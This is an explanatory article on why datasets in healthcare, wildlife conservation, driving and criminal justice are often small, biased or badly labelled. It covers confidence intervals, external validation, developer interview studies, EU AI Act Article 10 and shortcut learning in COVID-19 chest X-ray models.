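# Small, Biased and Newly Collected Datasets in Healthcare, Wildlife Conservation, Driving and Criminal Justice

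## What makes a dataset small, biased or badly labelled

Machine-learning systems help doctors read scans and ecologists sort photographs of wild animals. They also brake cars for pedestrians and estimate for courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Developers build such a system, or model, from a dataset, a collection of past examples whose patterns the model can apply to new cases. A wrong output can do serious harm in any of these fields. Developers in all four have often used whatever data they could collect or borrow, and the resulting datasets have been too small, unlike the cases the system later handled, or labelled with some wrong answers.

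Suppose a hospital wants software to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. The developers gather 10,000 old X-rays and give each one a label recording whether the patient had pneumonia, which is the answer the model learns to predict. The model learns from 8,000 of the X-rays, called the training data. The developers keep back the other 2,000 as test data and compare the model's answers with the labels. *Data Excellence for AI* (Aroyo, Lease and colleagues, 2021), a workshop report, describes training data as defining what a model should learn and test data as the means of measuring its progress. Wrong labels therefore teach the model wrong answers and make its test results unreliable.

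Records often lack the answer developers need, so developers use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. For example, an arrest may stand in for an offence. Some teams also adapt a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data, to their task. This can reduce the number of training examples they need, but they still need as many test cases.

A field is high-stakes if a system's errors can seriously harm people or other living beings. In healthcare, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point out in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that a missed pneumonia may delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. In conservation, a bad prediction can send rangers to the wrong valley while snares keep killing animals in the next. A car that fails to detect a child may hit the child. In criminal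 justice, a mistaken "high risk" rating can keep someone in jail who would have harmed nobody, and a mistaken "low risk" rating can free someone who goes on to hurt people.

### Counting cases, not rows

Suppose 1% of the 2,000 test X-rays show pneumonia. Software that labels every X-ray "healthy" is right 99% of the time but misses every case of pneumonia. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a similar example in which 100 of 10,000 patients are sick. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 sick patients has an accuracy of 94.9%, while labelling every patient healthy has an accuracy of 99.0%.

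A more useful figure is the detection rate, the share of sick patients that the model finds. Its denominator is the 20 sick patients, and the other 1,980 rows add nothing to it. If the model finds 18 of the 20, its detection rate in the test is 90%, but another 20 patients might have given 80% or 95%. Statisticians express this doubt as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. One standard method is the Wilson interval:

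(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of sick patients and z is 1.96. For 18 of 20, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The software misses three sick patients in ten at the lower end and about one in 36 at the upper end, and a hospital cannot determine from this test which is closer to the truth. For 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. The width shrinks with the square root of n, so ten times as many cases make it roughly a third as wide. If one patient in a hundred is sick, finding 200 cases takes 20,000 labelled X-rays.

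Medical test sets are often smaller than this. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of test sets from real imaging results. They found that classification (sorting images into categories) typically needs about 250 cases for an interval ten percentage points wide, while segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour) needs only about 50. They cite a median of 62 cases in segmentation papers from a large 2023 conference, which is tolerable for segmentation but would be far too few for classification.

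Repeated measurements also inflate the row count. In a constructed example, Baygin and colleagues consider 700 recordings from ten people. Treating the recordings as independent gives an accuracy of 85.7%, with an interval of 82.9% to 88.1%. When people are counted instead, the model is right for seven of the ten, with an interval of 35% to 93%, which includes the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

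Training data can be too small in the same way. *Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* describes a model built on 500 patients, only 111 of whom had the complicated form of the disease. The researchers later calculated that, with 50 candidate predictors, they would have needed about 340 such patients among some 1,540. Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, observe that developers of medical models often use too little data and rarely justify the amount. A field can have millions of records and still have too little data if almost none of them show the condition or event being studied.

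### Why more of the same data does not remove bias

Small size is at least a fault that more data can cure. Bias is different. Suppose that 90% of a dataset comes from one hospital, where the model is right 95% of the time, and 10% from other places, where it is right 70% of the time. The test then gives

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

If doctors go on to use the model equally in both settings, its real accuracy is

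0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

The ten-point gap is the error in the mix (0.9 − 0.5) multiplied by the difference in accuracy (0.95 − 0.70). The number of records appears nowhere in it. What extra records do change is the confidence interval, which closes in on the wrong number:

| Test cases | Correct | Accuracy in the test | 95% interval | Contains the true 82.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37 | 92.5% | 80.1–97.4% | Yes |
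| 1,000 | 925 | 92.5% | 90.7–94.0% | No |
| 100,000 | 92,500 | 92.5% | 92.3–92.7% | No |

More training data might raise the 70%, which would help, but the test would still overstate performance as long as the two accuracies differed. An easier remedy is open to developers who know the provenance of their data, meaning who collected each record, when, where, how and why. They can report the two accuracies separately and weight them by expected use. Even then, the figure for the other places is based on a tenth of the test cases. In a test of 1,000, that is 100 cases, and the interval runs from 60% to 78%.

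Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination provide a real case in which researchers could check the answer. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared a survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, against official counts. By May 2021 the survey overestimated the share of US adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. An online panel of about 1,000 people, whose organisers recruited by post and gave tablets to members without internet access, stayed close to the official figure. The paper splits the error of any such estimate into three factors:

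error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample and σ is the spread of the answers. ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and having had the vaccine, which stays close to zero in a random sample. With roughly 258 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of 0.01, too small for anyone to notice in the data, is enough to cause an error of about 16 points. Bradley and colleagues conclude that, for estimating the national rate, the 250,000 responses were worth fewer than ten from a random sample. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the corresponding result for election polls. If ρ and the sampled fraction of the population stay fixed, a poll's error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of n.

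*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccine study, argues that no single number can rate a survey for every purpose. It estimates that, for deciding which regions need resources, the survey's effective size is thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. The argument is fair in principle, since a bias that is equal everywhere cancels out when one compares places, but the survey's bias may not have been equal. In March 2021 its ranking of the states by vaccine uptake barely agreed with the official one (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is full agreement), though the correlation rose to 0.78 by May.

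Records from new sources can correct a bad mix in a dataset, but they also differ from the original records in other ways. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied models that predict deaths in intensive care, when a hospital that has used all its own records adds another hospital's. Sometimes accuracy fell, and sometimes results worsened for the patient group on which the model already performed worst. They attribute this to a trade-off between the benefit of more data and the harm of adding dissimilar patients, and suggest measuring how much two hospitals differ before pooling their data.

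### Four faults that are easy to confuse

*Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI* (Quaresmini and Primiero, 2023) distinguishes bias in the data from bias in the labels. Describing what goes wrong in practice requires two more terms.

- Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the cases in the dataset and those the system will meet. Example: every X-ray comes from a city teaching hospital, and the users are rural clinics.
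- Label bias means that the labels err systematically, for instance more often in one group or place. Example: a clinic seldom tests its older patients for a disease, so many who have it carry the label "healthy".
- Class imbalance means that one kind of case is far rarer than another. Example: 20 pneumonias in 2,000 X-rays.
- Distribution shift is a change between the training data and the data in use. Example: the hospital replaces its X-ray machines a year after the model's training.

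Label errors matter most when they follow a pattern. Scattered errors make what a model learns less precise, but it learns something false about a group when the errors cluster there. Rafferty and Rajan show how such errors arise when software derives labels from doctors' written reports. In one report, the radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the software matched the word and labelled the X-ray "pneumonia". Errors can also reinforce themselves through a feedback loop, in which a model's predictions determine which data people collect next.

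Class imbalance differs from the other problems because it may accurately reflect the world. Collins and colleagues consider it natural in patient data and warn against duplicating rare cases or discarding common ones, which distorts the data. Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) write in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* that deliberately over-representing a rare disease may help a model learn its patterns. The better approach probably depends on the task. A model that gives patients a percentage risk needs realistic proportions, while one that must recognise something rare in a picture needs enough examples of it. In both cases, the test data should keep the real proportions, because they affect how many of a model's alarms are correct. Baygin and colleagues calculate that if a model finds 80% of sick people and clears 90% of healthy people,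 89% of its alarms are correct when half the patients are sick, but only 0.8% are correct when one in a thousand is sick.

Schwabe and colleagues reviewed 62 publications and compiled a longer list of 15 dimensions of data quality for medicine. Developers are meant to judge these against a specific use, because X-rays that suit one hospital may be misleading at another.

### AUC and subgroup performance

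Many of these models output a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the model flags a case. Researchers who want to compare models without choosing a threshold use the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The sick patient scores higher in three of the four sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

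The AUC does not depend on how common the disease is. This makes it convenient for comparisons, but a model with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms. The AUC is also an average over patients, so it can hide differences in subgroup performance, which is a model's accuracy measured separately for one group, such as children or people with dark skin. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) applied one model of death from cardiovascular disease to 355,122 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The AUC was 0.761 in the half where the model was expected to do well and 0.708 in the other half.

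### What a test set from the same source cannot reveal

Developers usually create test data by splitting one dataset at random. Testing on this data shows whether a model has merely memorised its training examples, but it cannot reveal the faults above, because a random split spreads them evenly over both parts. If 90% of the training records come from one hospital, so do about 90% of the test records. If the labelling software misreads "no sign of pneumonia", the test labels contain the same error, and a model that repeats it is scored as correct. The test also misses shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in one dataset but have no stable connection with the disease, because they predict the label in the test data too.

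External validation tests a model on data from a place, time or source that was not used to build it. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven types of model on each of four public chest X-ray collections and tested every model on all four. One type, trained on the Spanish collection, had an AUC of 0.944 on held-back images from the same source, but 0.814, 0.646 and 0.578 on the three American collections. The same type, trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital, fell from 0.879 to 0.501 on images from Stanford, which is no better than guessing. Testing only on held-back images from the same source would have missed these falls. Models transferred well between some pairs of collections, with a loss of only about 0.02. Differences in labelling between the collections may account for part of the larger falls, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the images.

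Commercial products show the same pattern. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes an early model from the hospital-software company Epic for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. A review cited in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* found that most deep-learning models did worse on external data, and almost a quarter of studies reported a drop of more than 0.10.

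Models often, but not always, perform worse on data from outside the original study. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at an outside hospital and a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. Nobody could have predicted from the internal scores which model would do worse. Only 18.8% of the brain-tumour studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* included an external test, and the reviewers suspect that teams with stronger models are more willing to run one. If so, the published drops may understate the usual loss.

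## Why high-stakes fields often start without a dataset

An external test needs at least two datasets, and developers in high-stakes fields may start with none. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2021) write in *Data Smells in Public Datasets* that healthcare, wildlife preservation, autonomous driving and criminal justice "almost never have an existing dataset". Developers therefore have to collect data themselves, and the resulting datasets are often small and highly biased.

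They cite no evidence for this, and their study provides none. The three researchers took 25 of the most popular tables on Kaggle, a website where people share datasets, and searched them for "data smells", their name for early signs of trouble such as missing values or an unstated unit of measurement. The tables cover subjects such as avocado prices, Netflix listings and Marvel characters. A few concern health, including a heart-disease table of 302 rows and a breast-cancer table of 569. None concerns driving or criminal justice, and the closest to wildlife conservation is a table for estimating the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish. Because the study starts from existing datasets, it cannot count the fields that lack one. The researchers also did not examine how the values in each table were distributed, so they did not measure bias.

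It is more defensible to say that high-stakes fields seldom have a dataset that fits the task than to say they "almost never" have any dataset. A suitable dataset would contain enough of the cases that matter, come from the right place and have labels that people can trust, and the developers would have the right to use it. At least some tasks do have existing data. Rafferty and Rajan, for instance, had four public collections of chest X-rays.

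### Why suitable data are missing

Some events or objects are so rare that even a large dataset contains few examples of them. Kshirsagar, Robinson and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *Becoming Good at AI for Good*, drawing on projects that Microsoft researchers carried out with outside organisations in health, conservation and humanitarian aid. To label poultry barns in satellite images, for example, someone first has to find the barns in large stretches of countryside. In the researchers' experience, the labels often come from one area, so they have sampling bias as well as being scarce.

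An event can also destroy its own record. A product owner in vehicle-fleet analytics told Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, that the most violent crashes wreck the hardware that should record them. A team can study 10,000 crashes and still lack data on the most important 10%, which the product owner estimated account for 95% of fatal accidents. If that is right, a fleet with 100 fatal accidents would have data on about five of them. A fleet ten times the size would have data on about 50 out of 1,000, so the same share would be missing.

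More often, records exist but people kept them for another purpose. Companies often pay to collect data for a particular model, whereas the partners in these projects usually handed over what they already had. Kshirsagar's team, for example, worked on counting herd animals from satellite images. A person can count cattle whether each pixel covers 0.1 or 0.5 metres of ground, so an organisation that only wants the count has no reason to prefer either. But each animal spans a fifth as many pixels in each dimension in the coarser images, and a model trained only on the sharper ones will probably fail on them. Developers can correct for this if someone recorded the resolution of each image.

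Old records also preserve old mistakes. A credit-assessment developer in India, interviewed for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), used insurers' past decisions on claims as labels. The developer said that 10 to 15% of those decisions were wrong and that nobody could correct them. In some places there are no old records at all. The paper gives the example of how far people in rural areas walk to fetch water, which nobody consistently tracks.

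Labelling is a further obstacle because in these fields it often takes a specialist, such as a pathologist to find cancer in a tissue sample. Teams usually check such labels by having two specialists judge the same case and seeing whether they agree, but Sambasivan and colleagues found that teams often couldn't get enough of specialists' time to do this. One healthcare researcher in India pointed out that a clinician busy entering data is not paying attention to the patient. Money does not entirely solve the problem. An engineer in the car industry told Gopinath and colleagues that automatic checks cannot catch a misplaced lane marking in lidar data (distance measurements made with laser pulses), and that there are too many markings for people to check them all.

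Sometimes a suitable dataset exists but developers cannot get access to it. To build a collection of labelled chest X-rays, someone must match each image with a confidential patient record. The British government keeps a database of child abuse images that could help train software to detect such material, but other organisations cannot use it. A data owner may instead offer synthetic records, generated by a model to resemble the real ones, but Kshirsagar and colleagues warn that an attacker may still be able to work out whether a particular person was in the original data. Openly shared copies can also be incomplete. A Kaggle table for predicting pregnancy outcomes in India lacked key information from the original survey, and models built on it gave misleading predictions.

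Finally, data from one place may not suit another. An American clean-energy team trained a model on satellite images of the northeastern United States and then could not use it at the intended location, where the terrain, cloud cover and pollution were different. A healthcare developer in West Africa needed local specialists to explain how types of cancer varied between populations before the team could decide what a representative sample would be. A field can therefore have plenty of data worldwide while a particular clinic or nature reserve has none it can use.

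### What 53 developers reported in 2020

The best evidence on how often developers face these problems comes from video interviews that Sambasivan and colleagues at Google Research held between May and July 2020. They interviewed 53 people building AI for high-stakes uses, for about 75 minutes each. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States, ten in Nigeria, two in Kenya and one each in Uganda and Ghana. Health was the largest field, with 19 participants, followed by food and agriculture with ten.

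Of the participants interviewed, 74% had collected data from scratch, usually through local partners such as clinics or ranger patrols. Their university courses had taught them to build models on clean, ready-made tables, and many admitted that they were unprepared to collect data. Some gave up on projects as a result. Most participants in India and Africa collected their own data, while those in the United States largely reused satellite images, sensor readings and public datasets. The 74% therefore depends partly on whom the researchers chose to interview, and a sample with more Americans would have produced a lower figure.

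The study is best known for the term "data cascade". The researchers define this as a series of compounding events in which a problem with the data causes harm later on. The problem typically enters when a team collects or labels data, and becomes visible only once the model is in use. By then the team may have to repeat months of work or abandon the project. 92% of participants had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more. The researchers sorted the cascades into four types:

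| What set off the cascade | All 53 | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable physical conditions | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little expertise in the field of use | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

Teams like to train models on clean data from controlled settings, so physical conditions in the field cause problems. In an Indian road-safety project, bad weather could move a camera slightly, and the model then missed traffic violations. A healthcare developer described how a drop of oil or water on an image could make a model falsely detect cancer. These cascades took the longest to appear, in some cases two to three years.

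The clearest example of missing expertise comes from wildlife conservation in India. A team deployed a model that predicted where poachers would strike, but patrollers told them that the predicted sites were wrong. Working with the patrollers, the developers learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. A test on held-out data would not have revealed this gap. Because the patrols were already short of staff, following the model could have concentrated them in some areas and left others open to poachers.

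Incentives conflict when nurses, farmers or patrollers have to collect data on top of their ordinary work, often for no extra pay and without knowing what it is for. A wildlife researcher in the United States needed a GPS app to record a position every five minutes for a model, but people in the field often forgot to change the setting, so the app recorded only one an hour. A community health worker in India stopped taking care over data because doing so made no difference to the salary of 3,000 rupees a month. Paying more for data does not reliably solve the problem, since high payments sometimes led collectors to gather too much of one kind and skew the dataset.

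An American medical-robotics team lost four months of data because of poor documentation, after collaborators changed the format without understanding what depended on it. A participant who worked on criminal justice in India had to reject whole sets of records because information was missing. Good notes can prevent such losses. An aquaculture team collecting data in a Nordic sea recorded even the time of a lunch break, and later used that note to explain a fault and save a large part of the dataset.

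The study's title, a quote from a healthcare developer in India, points to a cause behind all four types. A new model can lead to publications and better jobs, while careful data work brings little recognition and clients are reluctant to pay for it.

These percentages may not hold beyond the 53 participants, who were not a random sample. The researchers recruited through developer groups, professional networks and personal contacts, and asked participants to suggest others. They relied on what participants told them and could not visit projects because of the pandemic. They also decided which of the reported problems counted as cascades. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% interval around the 92% would run from about 82% to 97%. The regional figures are much weaker because they rest on fewer people. The 57.1% for conflicting rewards in Africa represents eight people out of 14.

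The 92% is the share of interviewees who recalled at least one such problem, so it can't be used to estimate how many systems fail. The researchers interviewed nobody who worked on low-stakes products, so the study also cannot show that cascades are more common when the stakes are high. Only two participants worked mainly in wildlife conservation and four in public safety, a group that covers traffic violations and landslides as well as self-driving cars. The study is good evidence of what goes wrong in healthcare and how, but it offers only a few useful cases from the other three fields.

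### What foundation models have changed

In 2020 most of these teams were training fairly small models for single tasks. Three later studies cover the period when foundation models became common, but none gives a figure comparable to the 74%.

The largest is a survey of 185 practitioners in 24 EU countries, which began in November 2024 and is reported in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026). Asked about the problems they faced with data, 43% named missing critical values (95% interval 36–50%), 41% a lack of documentation (34–48%), 33% incorrect values (27–40%) and 30% bias (24–37%). The intervals again assume a random sample, but the researchers sent the link to contacts in more than 50 organisations, asked them to pass it on and posted it in online groups. As with the vaccination surveys, an estimate with a narrow interval can still be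 wrong if the respondents are unrepresentative.

The 30% figure for bias may well be too low. Respondents whose teams took steps to represent groups fairly were also more likely to report bias as a problem (a correlation of 0.58). Wang and colleagues suggest that teams take such steps where the problem is already visible. Teams that never compare groups are also likely to miss differences between them. The most common reason for dealing with data problems, which 68% of respondents gave, was their effect on the model's measured performance. That gives teams a reason to act only if testing can detect the problem, and a test set from the same source as the training data often cannot.

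Gopinath and colleagues give more detail on foundation models. Between April and June 2026, they interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations for 45 to 60 minutes each. Nine of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, three on telecommunications, and the rest on industrial automation, data services or foundation models.

The people who build foundation models worried less about finding enough data than about whether they could lawfully use it. One participant, whose organisation accepts only text with a permissive licence or an explicit contract, said that work can halt because it is impossible to tell legal from illegal data at that scale. Privacy law makes this harder because a person in the EU can demand that a company delete their data, but deleting the record does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

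Developers can also now generate the examples they lack, which works well in some cases. One participant trusted computer-generated scenes more than real outdoor measurements for teaching a model to judge depth, because the distances in a generated scene are exact. Another used artificial scenarios for rare driving situations. But another participant explained why generated data often disappoint when there are few real examples. If a team has five images of a rare skin condition, all of mild cases, a generator trained on them will mostly produce more mild cases. The dataset grows, but it still lacks severe cases and borderline ones that the model might confuse with another disease.

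Engineers have also begun to use models to check their data. One engineer's team trains a model on all its labelled driving data, runs it over the same data and looks for recordings where the model's prediction differs sharply from the label. These mismatches often mean the label is wrong, and people then correct it. The method finds scattered errors in more data than people could review. It is much less effective against label bias, because if the annotators all made the same mistake, the model learns that mistake too and its prediction agrees with the label.

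Older driving software had separate parts for recognising objects, planning a route and steering, so engineers could tell which part had failed. Newer systems often use one large model that drives directly from camera images. One participant traced a car's tendency to favour one direction to an uneven mix of regions in the training data. With a single large model, finding such a cause takes repeated experiments.

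Only a few people gave each account, and the study doesn't report what share of participants they were. One researcher did the coding, and none of the listed fields is healthcare, conservation or criminal justice. The accounts do suggest that foundation models ease the shortage of training examples but don't supply the data that was hardest to get in 2020. Fatal crashes are still missing from the fleet's records, and a hospital would still need data from its own patients to find out whether a model works there.

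### What EU law requires of the data

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest rules to systems it classes as high-risk, and Article 10 covers the data behind them. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, training, validation and testing data must be relevant to the system's purpose, representative, complete and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups concerned. Developers have to assess whether a dataset suits the purpose, look for biases, and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

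The article sets goals but does not specify how to meet them, how many cases a test needs, or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The Act covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so it does not cover a risk score made in the United States for American courts.

Checking for bias often requires sensitive data. A hospital cannot compare a model's accuracy across ethnic groups unless it knows which patients belong to which group, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such information. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, under strict safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the Act to extend the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI systems. They may process such data only where strictly necessary to find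 and correct bias.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 10, which had been due to apply from August 2026. In its preamble the European Union gives as reasons the late arrival of technical standards and of national bodies to assess compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, lists two new dates. Which one applies depends on the field, and two of the four fields have no date at all:

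| Field | How Article 10 applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Directly, to the uses in policing and the courts that the Act lists as high-risk (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Healthcare | Directly, where AI is a safety component of a medical device that needs outside assessment (Annex I, Section A) | 2 August 2028 |
| Driving | Indirectly, once EU vehicle law adopts corresponding requirements (Annex I, Section B) | No fixed date |
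| Wildlife conservation | Not among the high-risk uses | – |

The rules for healthcare may still change. The amendment allows the European Commission to limit particular requirements for a product if existing law on that product already gives equal protection, and this could apply to medical devices, among other products. Developers in every field are also still waiting for most of the standards that set out how to comply in practice. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

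Many teams would struggle to meet Article 10 today. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025, most of them in finance or auditing and one in health. No participant's organisation had a unified set of tools for the bias checks that the article requires, and teams wrote their own scripts for each case. The researchers also asked what participants' teams would actually do in hypothetical situations. In one, an outside supplier offered a promising dataset with incomplete records of its origin. Several participants said they would block it until someone had established where it came from and whether they could lawfully use it. Another admitted that they might experiment with it anyway to see whether it helped. In a second situation, a model already in use worked badly for one group. Participants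 knew that fixing it might require new data, but one engineer said the business would want to keep the model running, so the team would have to negotiate.

A company that builds a high-risk system on another supplier's foundation model is responsible for showing that the system meets the rules, but the supplier may keep much of the necessary technical information secret. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in systems that screen job applicants. A hospital-software firm that adapted another company's model would likewise have to account for data that it did not collect and may never see.

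## Chest images collected during the COVID-19 pandemic

When COVID-19 appeared, no dataset of patients with the disease existed, so developers assembled one within weeks from whatever images they could find. Some hospitals did not have enough PCR tests, the laboratory tests that detect the virus in a swab. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* explains that chest X-rays are cheap, fast and possible with portable equipment, but recognising COVID-19 on one reliably takes a radiologist with more than ten years' experience. Developers hoped software could read the images instead, and they went ahead even though the European Society of Radiology strongly advised against X-rays as a first-line test.

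### How the collections came about

Many teams took their COVID-19 X-rays from a public collection on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Its organisers had gathered the images from figures in scientific papers and from other websites. Many such collections let anyone upload images without proof that the patient had the disease. Authors also tend to publish unusual or severe cases, so mild ones were probably underrepresented.

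Developers also needed X-rays of people without COVID-19, and took them from older hospital collections. One popular set contained 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States, dating from 1992 to 2015. Another contained X-rays of children aged one to five, some with ordinary pneumonia. Michael Roberts, who led a review of this research, says in the University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2* that a model trained on sick adults and children without COVID-19 would be useful only for telling adults from children. Of the 62 papers his team examined closely, 16 used the children's X-rays, and the developers often did not mention the patients' ages.

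Other people then merged these collections and published the results under new names. Roberts's team calls them "Frankenstein datasets". The creators of one merged set did not realise that one of the collections they combined already contained another, so the same X-ray could end up in both the training and test data. One team reported an external validation on a merged set that included the images it had trained on. Few of these sets came with a clear record of provenance, so such overlaps were hard to notice.

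### How separate sources create a shortcut

Suppose a developer trains a model on 400 COVID-19 X-rays from websites and 400 normal ones from a single hospital. X-rays usually carry a small letter marking the patient's left or right side, and this hospital's letters have their own style. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce the errors in its predictions. An adjustment that makes the model respond to the hospital's letter reduces the error on all 400 hospital images at once. Signs of disease in the lungs are much harder to learn, because they vary between patients and some infected people have none. Once the model relies on the letter, it makes few errors, so further training does little to make it use the lungs.

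The test images come from the same two sources, so the model scores almost perfectly on them. At a new hospital, images of sick and healthy patients have the same style of letter, so the model can't use it to tell them apart.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes such data as close to "worst-case confounding". All the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, so the source predicts the label perfectly. More images from the same two sources would not help. A common remedy, training the model to ignore anything that reveals where an image came from, also fails because the model would have to ignore anything that reveals the disease.

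Maguolo and Nanni demonstrated the problem in April 2020 by removing the lungs from the images. A model could still distinguish X-rays in the GitHub collection from those in the children's set, with AUCs between 0.92 and almost 1.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later tested datasets for particular shortcuts using "detectives", which are models that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as the sharpness of an image. If a detective can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an early public dataset made by computer scientists, had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast. Three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither of these shortcuts, though they may contain others.

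### What the models attended to

DeGrave and colleagues at the University of Washington built models the same way as the published ones and trained them on two datasets. One used the usual mixture of GitHub and NIH images. The other was meant to be a fairer combination, because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain and a single research team had published them.

| Dataset | COVID-19 status | Collection | X-rays | Share with the front-to-back view |
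|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Positive | GitHub, from papers and websites | 408 | 26% |
| Mixed | Negative | NIH, one American hospital | 112,120 | 40% |
| Valencia | Positive | BIMCV-COVID-19+, several hospitals | 1,596 | 58% |
| Valencia | Negative | PadChest, one hospital | 96,270 | 5% |

DeGrave and colleagues report that each model had an AUC above 0.99 on held-back images from its own dataset, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other dataset. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the models lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing.

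The Valencia models failed in this way as well, and the last column of the table suggests one possible reason. Radiographers usually send the beam through the patient from back to front, but often reverse it for people who are too ill to stand in the standard position. If a share *a* of the COVID-19 images has the front-to-back view, and a share *b* of the others does, a rule that looks only at the view has

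AUC = ½ + (a − b)/2

For Valencia, this gives ½ + (0.58 − 0.05)/2, or about 0.77, without any information about the lungs. The same rule gets 0.43 on the mixed dataset, worse than guessing. The calculation shows how much the view alone could contribute, but a real model combines many features.

The researchers also tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better. The drop remained when they counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs were not the cause.

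To find out what the models were using, the team made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted side letters, arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. A saliency map can mislead, so the team also edited X-rays and measured the effect. They swapped the side letters between a COVID-19 image and a normal one. The model gives its answer as log odds, L, which convert to a probability by

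p = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

The new letter raised the normal X-ray's score from −13.86 to −0.01, which took the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The COVID-19 image's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a probability of about 99%.

In another test, the team trained software to make normal X-rays look like COVID-19 ones, and COVID-19 X-rays look normal. The software changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added or removed letters and altered the image borders. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that less than half of the models' performance came from real signs of the disease. Few developers had released their trained models, so the team tested replicas, and the exact share may differ for any particular published system.

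### Few models were fit for use

Roberts's team searched for papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020 on models that diagnose COVID-19, or predict its course, from X-rays or CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images). The University of Cambridge reports that they found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after an initial screening and examined 62 in detail. None of the 62 described a model of potential clinical use, and 48 had tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data.

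The team excluded most of the other papers because they described their methods too poorly to be reproduced. Some may have contained a good model, but a hospital could not have known which. The reviewers also judged the papers without running the models, so the result shows a lack of evidence that the models worked but does not prove that all of them failed.

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a review that was updated until 2022. Its April 2020 search had already found 34 models that used medical images. The third update assessed 232 models of all kinds, and every one had a high or unclear risk of bias, according to the journal's notice, *Update to living systematic review on prediction models*.

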